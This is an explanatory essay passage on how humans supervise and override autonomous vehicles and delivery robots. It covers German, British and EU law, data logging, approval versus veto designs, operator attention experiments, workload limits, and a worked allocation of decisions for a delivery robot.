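German law is unusually specific about overrides. Sections 1d to 1g of the Road Traffic Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909, last amended May 2026) cover driverless vehicles in approved areas. Each vehicle has a "technical supervisor", a human who can remotely switch off the automated driving and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle all the time.

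Section 1e, paragraph 2, lists what the vehicle's equipment must be able to do. Under number 5, the vehicle must check any manoeuvre that the supervisor sets. If the manoeuvre would endanger other road users or bystanders, the vehicle must not carry it out and must instead put itself into a minimal risk condition. The Act defines this as coming to a halt in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on. Under number 8, the supervisor or the passengers must be able to deactivate the vehicle at any time, which also makes it put itself into a minimal risk condition.

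The supervisor can therefore always stop the vehicle by deactivating it, but deactivation does not let them steer it, and the Act gives them no way to make the vehicle perform a manoeuvre it has classified as dangerous. Slavkovik and colleagues recommend the same arrangement for refusals that protect other people, and it has the same drawback. If the depot truck were on a German street and misclassified smoke as an obstacle, the supervisor would have to send someone to move it.

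Number 5 also leaves the hardest part open because it doesn't specify how probable the harm must be for "would endanger" to apply. When hazards are rare, a vehicle that refuses at every suspicion will mostly refuse safe orders. It is also unclear whether the check would have helped the robotaxi in Austin, which had asked a human because its own software was unsure.

The duties of the people involved match the depot table fairly well. The owner must maintain the vehicle and ensure that someone does the supervisor's job. The manufacturer must carry out a risk assessment, train the people involved and make a binding declaration that the vehicle meets the requirements of section 1e, including the refusal of dangerous manoeuvres. If a vehicle obeys a plainly dangerous instruction, that declaration makes it harder for the manufacturer to put all the blame on the supervisor.

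When the vehicle proposes a manoeuvre, such as crossing into the oncoming lane to get past an accident, the supervisor must assess it and approve it only if the data allow a judgement and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), an earlier government draft, required the supervisor to approve a proposed manoeuvre as soon as the vehicle displayed it and the data allowed an assessment. The Bundesrat, parliament's upper house, objected that staying put might sometimes be the only safe choice. The draft could have forced the supervisor to approve a bad proposal and then answer for it.

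Victims can claim compensation before anyone has settled who was at fault. Under section 7 of the Act, the owner of a motor vehicle is generally liable for the harm its operation causes, even if the owner did nothing wrong. Vehicles that can't exceed 20 km/h are exempt, but the 2021 bill removed this exemption for vehicles driving autonomously, which affects slow shuttles and delivery robots. The bill also required the owner to take out liability insurance for the supervisor. German law thus fills the responsibility gap as far as money is concerned. Who did what still matters if the owner tries to recover the money from the manufacturer or blames the supervisor.

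### Britain and the European Union

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle counts as travelling autonomously only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it with a view to intervening immediately. A company therefore can't have its vehicle treated as self-driving while relying on a remote human to catch the software's mistakes at the last moment. This prevents one common way of creating a moral crumple zone, in which a human is blamed for a failure they had little control over.

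Once the government has authorised a vehicle as self-driving, a company called the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how it drives. While the system is engaged, a person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for most offences arising from the driving, unless they ignore a demand to take over. If nobody on board has that role, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. Companies that withhold safety information or give false information can commit a crime. Under an earlier law from 2018, the insurer must compensate victims first and recover the money later from whoever was at fault.

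The Act has no equivalent of the German rule on refusing a remote human's manoeuvre. It requires vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and leaves much of the technical detail to regulations and each authorisation's conditions. In June 2025 the government said it planned to have the full system in force in the second half of 2027, with small pilot services from spring 2026.

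Unlike Germany's number 5, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act protects the human's power to override the machine and doesn't say when the machine may override the human. It requires that humans can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the temptation to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a safe stop. A vehicle that blocks a dangerous command could comply if the human could still stop it, as in Germany. It is unclear whether a refusal counts as an "output" that the human must be able to reverse. If it does, Article 14 would be in tension with the German rule.

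The conflict is mostly theoretical for cars because the AI Act largely leaves road vehicles, civil aviation and marine equipment to their own safety laws. Article 14 does not bind them directly, but the EU must take its requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. The Act also excludes systems that exclusively serve military, defence or national security purposes, so armed drones come under other rules, such as Directive 3000.09 for US forces.

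The AI Act originally set the duties for most high-risk systems to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest.

### What the log has to contain

Section 1g of the German Act requires the owner to store thirteen kinds of data. They cover a good part of what an investigator would need after one of the depot cases, but not all of it:

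| Question in the dispute | Record that would answer it | On the German list? |
|---|---|---|
| What did the operator order? | Every command, with the times of sending and arrival | Yes, commands sent to the vehicle from outside |
| What could the operator see? | The pictures on the screen, and how old they were | Only the network delay and bandwidth |
| What did the vehicle detect? | Sensor data, and what the software took the object to be | Not expressly |
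| What did the vehicle do instead? | The altered command and the rule behind it | Partly: speed, acceleration, and which safety system acted and what triggered it |
| Did the operator know, and could they cancel? | Warnings on the screen, the current mode and the operator's inputs | Not expressly |
| Which software was running? | Version number | Yes |

Gaps in a log can shift blame onto the operator. A log with every command but no sensor data would show the operator's mistakes clearly and the vehicle's hardly at all. For the truck that swerved at a shadow, such a log would include the swerve and perhaps the name of the system that caused it. Without the scanner's data, nobody could show that there had been no wall, and the manufacturer could argue that the truck had reacted to something real.

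The Act also requires the owner to store the data when the supervisor intervenes, when there is an accident or near-accident, when the vehicle changes lanes or swerves unexpectedly, and when operation is disrupted. The list doesn't name refused orders, though a refusal would often count as one of these events. Refusals deserve their own entry because, without one, an owner can't work out how often the vehicle refuses or how often it is right to, and a refusal that causes harm away from the vehicle may leave no record.

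Existing rules for cars with a driver on board are better in this respect. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a recorder to log each time the system reduces or suppresses the driver's input. But it allows the time stamps to be off by up to a second, which can be too much. Suppose the truck's log shows that the scanner detected the worker at 14:02:07.1, and the control room's log shows that the operator sent "continue" at 14:02:07.3. It looks as if the operator told the truck to continue after the detection. But if the control room's clock is 0.4 seconds fast, the operator sent the order at 14:02:06.9, before the scanner detected the worker. The two clocks have to agree to within a small fraction of the network delay, and the log should show when they were last synchronised.

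In Germany the owner stores the vehicle's data, and the owner may be the party that an injured person is suing. The Act therefore gives people with a legal claim from an accident the right to demand the stored data they need for it. The manufacturer must equip the vehicle so that the owner can store all the listed data. This duty was missing from the government's draft, and the Bundesrat had suggested it.

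The Bundesrat also wanted the owner to store the supervisor's name, because an injured person may otherwise struggle to find out which employee of an outside contractor was on duty. The final list doesn't include the name, although the authorities can obtain it from the owner. A victim who has the name can sue the person who made the mistake, but storing it also makes the supervisor the easiest person for everyone else to blame.

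## How can a human be kept in the decision loop?

A complete log can show that an operator had no chance to prevent an accident, but only after it has happened. For operators to have a real chance, designers have to give them information about what the vehicle is doing and why, enough time to respond, the competence to judge the situation, and controls that can change the outcome.

*Humanwashing* (2026) distinguishes an information loop, in which a person sees the data, from a control loop, in which the person's actions affect what the machine does. An operator with a perfect live picture but a joystick that doesn't work is only in the information loop.

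The same person can be in the loop for one of a vehicle's decisions and on the loop for another. The car described in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) changes lanes only if a human confirms, so the human is in the loop for that decision. It picks its own route unless a human objects, which puts the human on the loop. In an emergency, it brakes too quickly for anyone to intervene.

### Four seconds of work in three seconds

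Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s towards an obstacle 30 m away, which it will reach in three seconds. The operator is at the screen and has a working brake button.

| Step | Time it takes | Time since the obstacle appeared |
|---|---|---|
| The video reaches the operator | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |
| The operator notices the obstacle | 2.0 s | 2.3 s |
| The operator decides and presses the button | 1.4 s | 3.7 s |
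| The command reaches the vehicle | 0.3 s | 4.0 s |

The vehicle hits the obstacle while the operator is still deciding. The command has to arrive well before the impact, within two seconds, because a vehicle that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10 m to stop. Eliminating network delay would save only 0.6 seconds.

The operator could make this decision if the vehicle detected the obstacle from 50 m away. If it detected the obstacle from only 30 m away, it would have to stay below about 6.5 m/s. If neither is practical, the vehicle has to brake by itself, and the human's influence has to come earlier. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* counts a person as on the loop if they set the trigger distance for emergency braking beforehand, even though they can't intervene during the emergency.

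Operators can't reliably judge how long they take to notice a problem. Scimex's *Vehicle automation can leave drivers “out of the loop” and at risk* describes a simulator study at Macquarie University in Australia. People rated their situation awareness higher when the car drove itself than when they drove, but they were slower to recognise hazards. A designer should therefore check the two-second figure in the table by testing operators who have been watching for a while.

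### Approval or veto?

When there is time for a human to decide, the vehicle can either wait for approval or act unless the operator vetoes the action. The two designs differ when the operator doesn't answer. Suppose a vehicle makes 100 proposals, of which 90 are good and 10 are bad. The operator judges perfectly but is too busy to answer a fifth of each kind in time. A vehicle that needs approval loses 18 good actions, while one that acts unless vetoed carries out 2 bad ones. Approval is therefore better here if a bad action does more than nine times as much harm as losing a good one.

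If the operator misses half of the proposals, the numbers become 45 and 5, so the ratio stays the same. Whether the robot should wait for approval or act unless someone objects depends on how often it is right and how much harm it can do. It should usually need approval to pull into an oncoming lane, but it can take a slower street unless someone objects.

Experiments haven't settled which design works better. In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), twelve people, mostly military officers and trainees, each had four simulated drones and a list of targets to destroy. Three people worked from a table of times and three from a visual timeline. Another three had a timeline with computer suggestions for spreading out their work. For the last three, the computer armed and fired the weapons after giving them up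 to 30 seconds to veto each action.

When plans changed often, the veto group scored significantly higher than the group with suggestions, though not significantly higher than the other two. The four groups destroyed only eight targets by mistake in total, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant, though the report's summary includes a warning that the veto group destroyed more.

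The group with suggestions wasn't a fair test of approval either. Its members still armed and fired by hand, and they did badly largely because they spent so much time asking for later deadlines. Mitchell and colleagues note that in an earlier study of drone supervision, approval produced better results than a veto or manual control.

Approval can also fail as a safeguard when the operator does answer. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents in which they had to approve what the automation proposed. Each descent contained a conflict, such as an air traffic instruction with incompatible goals or an instruction that the automation carried out inappropriately. The pilots often missed these conflicts, especially under time pressure. When the conflict was in how the automation carried out an instruction, they were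 most likely to miss it if the automation did more than they expected.

A request for approval should list everything the vehicle intends to do. If it asks only to "pass the parked van", the operator may agree without realising that the route also crosses a cycle lane.

Operators who have other tasks are more likely to approve without checking. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Explanations help, but *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), which tested people choosing between uncrewed vehicles for a task, notes that greater transparency can also make people more inclined to agree with the machine.

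### Ordering a play

Operators can also make more of their decisions before the vehicle sets off. In a "play", the operator orders a whole manoeuvre by name and sets limits on it, and the software fills in the details. Miller and Parasuraman compared this to a sports team's playbook in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007). The operator and the machine share a model that breaks each task into smaller ones, so the operator can delegate as much or as little as they like. One operator might just order a drone to inspect a bridge, while another also specifies the height and each turn.

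*Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* (Draper, Calhoun and colleagues, 2017) reports that plays let a single operator manage a dozen simulated vehicles defending a military base. For example, the operator could order air surveillance of a building, and the software would recommend an aircraft and plan its route.

*A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005) tested plays in three experiments where participants supervised up to eight robots in a simulated game of capture the flag, using plays, individual waypoints or both. The flexible interface improved performance. Freedy, Weltman and colleagues (2007), in *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness*, call this a partial validation because the game was fairly simple.

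Freedy and colleagues also give a reason to prefer plays to adaptive autonomy. With plays, the operator changes how much the machine decides. They argue that if the machine makes that change without the user's approval or knowledge, its unpredictability may outweigh the benefits of automation.

Plays can also prevent some overrides. The operator of the French battery robot could have ordered it to read the target and stay until the charge fell to 15 per cent. That order would have given the robot some information about how much the reading was worth, and the robot would have been following it when it left at 15 per cent. But an operator may forget a limit set an hour ago, or set one that turns out to be wrong. Some situations will not fit any play, and an operator used to calling plays may be out of practice at steering when one arises.

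### Putting the message where the operator is looking

Most operators in the original French experiment never saw the battery warning because they were watching the video. Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011), in *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, tested a way to get operators' attention. Using the same kind of robot and mission, they randomly assigned 12 people to receive only the usual warnings and 11 to have their video interrupted when the battery ran low. The video disappeared for one second, an explanation of the robot's behaviour appeared for three seconds, and the video then returned with the explanation over it for another three. The robot stood still throughout this sequence.

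| After the low-battery event | Usual warnings | Video interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Let the robot go home | 4 of 12 | 10 of 11 |
| Share of viewing time spent on the video | 91% | 60% |
| Areas of the screen looked at, on average | 4.7 | 7.8 |
| Heart rate above resting level, in beats per minute | 11.5 | 1.6 |

Chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one in the first row only about one time in a hundred. Within a second of the video disappearing, nine of the eleven people had looked at another part of the screen, five of them at the battery gauge. All eleven noticed the low battery. Only one person kept the robot at the target, and did so deliberately, believing that it had enough charge left. That person may have been wrong about the battery but was in control of the decision, unlike the eight who persisted without noticing the warning.

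This experiment had a control group and random assignment, so it is much stronger evidence than the original one. But the interrupted group got a blank screen, an explanation in the middle of it and a stationary robot, all at the same time. The explanation might have worked just as well on top of a continuous picture. Someone should test that, because removing the picture is the riskiest part. A vehicle moving at 5 m/s travels 5 m during a one-second blank.

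Dehais and colleagues recommend the method only as a last resort, when ordinary alerts have failed and safety is at risk. It suits a ground robot that can stop, but for a drone near trees, showing the message over the video without blanking it would be safer.

### Alerts that tell the operator to wait

An operator who steps in unnecessarily can also cause trouble, for instance by cancelling a correct override. Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, studied this in a simulated control room at Coventry University in England. Twenty-four people each watched videos from three, five, seven and nine automated vehicles in separate 15-minute trials. They had to pass a vehicle to another operator when it needed help. Each video had a timer and a short message about why the vehicle had stopped. After a vehicle had stood still for ten seconds, the border of its video usually turned amber,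 meaning the stop was probably temporary.

The researchers expected people to miss more problems without the amber border, so during one stop in each trial they kept the border from turning amber. But people intervened more often without it, both when the vehicle needed help and when it didn't. The amber border had apparently reassured them that the vehicle had detected the delay, which prevented needless interventions but also some useful ones.

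The test doesn't show what would happen with an interface that never had an amber border. The unchanged border always came during a vehicle's final stop, after participants had learned to expect amber, so they may have taken its absence for a fault.

The longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely participants were to intervene (correlation of 0.83). More than half of the needless interventions came while passengers were getting in or out, which participants said they had no way to monitor. Some suggested adding a camera inside the vehicle or more messages.

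The messages had the strongest effect. People intervened 92 per cent of the time when a vehicle asked for help and held back 94 per cent of the time when it didn't. So if a car delays carrying out an order because a cyclist is passing, the message "waiting for cyclist" might stop the operator from cancelling the delay. But the figures also suggest that operators rarely challenge the vehicle's assessment. If it reports a traffic jam when it is stuck behind parked cars, it may wait a long time for help.

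Bogg and Birrell recommend that the vehicle send a message when it is working as expected and none when it is uncertain. An advantage is that operators would be more likely to step in if the message system broke. But an uncertain vehicle that can identify what it needs should still request it, since people nearly always respond to requests.

### Overruling the override

In the French experiments, operators could overrule the robot at any time by moving the joystick. That should be the normal arrangement, but there are a few cases in which the vehicle should not accept the operator's command:

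- An emergency manoeuvre will be over before the operator can respond to it. Interrupting it halfway could be worse than either finishing it or never starting, so the operator should get control back once the vehicle is safe.
- The operator sent the command before seeing the reason for the override. The vehicle can check this by comparing the time of the command with the time when the explanation appeared on the operator's screen.
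- The command would endanger other people, and the operator doesn't dispute that they are there.
- The vehicle can no longer do what the operator wants, like a drone with only enough charge to land.

The third case doesn't cover an operator who says that the "pedestrian" is a shadow. The operator could still be wrong, but the vehicle can limit the damage by moving slowly when it obeys. A 40 kg robot has 45 joules of kinetic energy at 1.5 m/s but only 5 joules at 0.5 m/s. The robot could let the operator overrule a stop, but then move only at the lower speed and stop if its bumper touches anything. A car is heavy enough to crush someone even at walking pace, so it would need a second sensor or a person at the scene to confirm that the way is clear.

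### Practising with staged overrides

One announced practice run wasn't enough for most of the French operators who received only the usual warnings. Training should therefore include unannounced overrides that happen while the operator is busy with something else.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes a similar test for people who approve the actions of AI agents in finance. The testers insert proposals that look normal but contain a serious mistake, and block them before they can do any harm. If people approve these proposals, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the company's policy specifies. The owner of a delivery robot could send its operator a proposed route across a closed road and see whether the operator approves it, while keeping the robot still.

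Many such tests are needed to show that an operator is reliable. An operator who catches all 20 staged mistakes could still have a true miss rate as high as 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The tests also have to be rare and realistic enough that operators don't treat every strange request as a drill.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends measuring how long a person takes to gain competent control, as well as how long they take to acknowledge the request to take over. If an operator grabs the joystick after two seconds but needs another ten to work out where the robot is, the takeover took twelve seconds.

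### How many vehicles can one person handle?

*Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), which reports the main results of the Coventry experiment, notes that earlier estimates ranged from two to twelve vehicles per person. Participants in the experiment had the best situation awareness with five vehicles and monitored best with five to seven. They could cope with nine for a short time. With three, they tended to micromanage and handed over vehicles that didn't need help. Coventry University describes five as enough to keep operations efficient without overwhelming the operator.

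These numbers apply to people who only watch for problems and pass each one to someone else, as the participants did. An operator who also has to solve the problems can handle fewer vehicles. Suppose each robot requests help three times an hour and each request takes two minutes to handle. Five robots then keep the operator busy 50 per cent of the time, and eight robots 80 per cent. In the standard queueing model for random requests, the average wait before the operator starts on a request is two minutes with five robots and eight minutes with eight. The real waits would be somewhat shorter, because a robot that is already waiting doesn't make new requests.

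Lost situation awareness, such as not noticing that a drone needs attention, may be a bigger problem than waiting in a queue. In simulations by Mitchell and colleagues, it caused 63 per cent of the drones' lost time when plans changed rarely and 72 per cent when they changed often. Queues caused only 5 and 11 per cent. The rest, about 32 and 17 per cent, passed while the operator was already dealing with the drone. A faster interface could have shortened that part and the queues, but most of the lost time would have remained. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the need to stay aware of events puts a clear upper limit on how many vehicles one person can supervise.

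How many vehicles one person can supervise depends on what supervision involves. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), a single commander directed a large mixed swarm by choosing its mission plans and tactics. A person in that role can decide where the swarm goes but can't check each robot's overrides. Waymo has about 43 cars for each remote agent on duty. This is possible because its agents answer questions and don't watch the cars in between.

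The law may limit an operator to fewer vehicles than human attention would allow. ASSURE (2021), a research alliance that studies drone safety, reported that American rules at the time barred one person from operating several small drones at once.

### Can a human check make things worse?

A human reviewer will sometimes reject good decisions. Suppose a vehicle's software makes 1,000 decisions and gets 990 right. A reviewer catches 7 of the 10 mistakes but wrongly rejects 2 per cent of the correct decisions, or about 20. The review has raised the total number of mistakes from 10 to about 23, although many of the new ones may be harmless delays.

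The result is better if the human reviews fewer decisions. Suppose the software sends the reviewer only the 50 decisions it is least sure about, and these include 8 of the 10 mistakes. At the same rates, the reviewer catches five or six of them and wrongly rejects about one correct decision, which leaves about five mistakes. This works only if the software is usually unsure when it is wrong, since the reviewer never sees its confident mistakes.

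A more cynical objection is that companies keep a human in the loop mainly to have someone to blame. The operator then becomes a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. This can happen even if the company means well. An operator who has three seconds to approve each of several hundred requests a day will eventually approve a mistake, and the approval will be logged under their name. The staged tests also help with this problem, because they can show that nobody could have done the job properly at that speed.

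Neither objection is a reason to leave people out altogether. Software measures distances and brakes faster, but people are usually better placed to decide what a trip is for, whether a police officer's wave overrides a red light, or what to do about something the software has never encountered. People can get legal questions wrong too, as the remote agent in Austin did. They need to understand the situation and have enough time to decide, and the vehicle should stay somewhere safe while they do.

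### Dividing the decisions for one delivery robot

The following allocation is for a 40 kg delivery robot that travels on pavements at up to 1.5 m/s. Its operator supervises four others.

| Time available | Decision | Who decides | What others can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 second | Brake for someone who steps out | Robot | The owner sets the braking distance beforehand |
| 1 to 10 seconds | Wait for a pedestrian or go around | Robot | The operator can stop the robot |
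| 10 seconds to 2 minutes | Use the road to get past roadworks | Operator, by approval | The robot can wait for traffic or refuse |
| 10 seconds to 2 minutes | Move on after a suspected false alarm | Operator | The robot keeps to 0.5 m/s and stops if it touches anything |
| 1 to 10 minutes | Go home because the battery is low | Robot, unless the operator vetoes it | The operator can delay the return while there is charge to spare |
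| Hours or days | How much a delivery matters and which streets to use | Owner | The operator sets limits for each trip in a play |

At 1.5 m/s, the robot reaches a person who steps out one metre ahead in two-thirds of a second. With a delay of 0.1 seconds and braking at 3 m/s², it stops within about 53 cm. If an operator needed four seconds to react, the robot would travel 6 m before it began to brake, so the robot has to make the first decision.

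Now suppose the robot is delivering medicine and finds the pavement closed for roadworks. It stops and requests permission to drive 12 m on the road, and the request appears over the video. The operator looks at the picture for 15 seconds and approves. The approval is valid for ten seconds. A van is coming, so the robot waits eight seconds before it goes.

While the robot is at the customer's door, its charge falls to 18 per cent, and it announces that it will leave in one minute. It needs 10 per cent to get home and keeps 5 per cent in reserve, so it has 3 per cent to spare. The operator has just heard from the customer, who is on the way down in a slow lift, and cancels the return. Standing still uses half a per cent a minute, so the robot can wait another six minutes before drawing on the reserve.

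If the customer still hasn't appeared by then, the decision depends on what the robot is carrying. The owner has already allowed operators to use the reserve for medicine, which gives the customer ten more minutes. If the robot were carrying groceries, it would go home.
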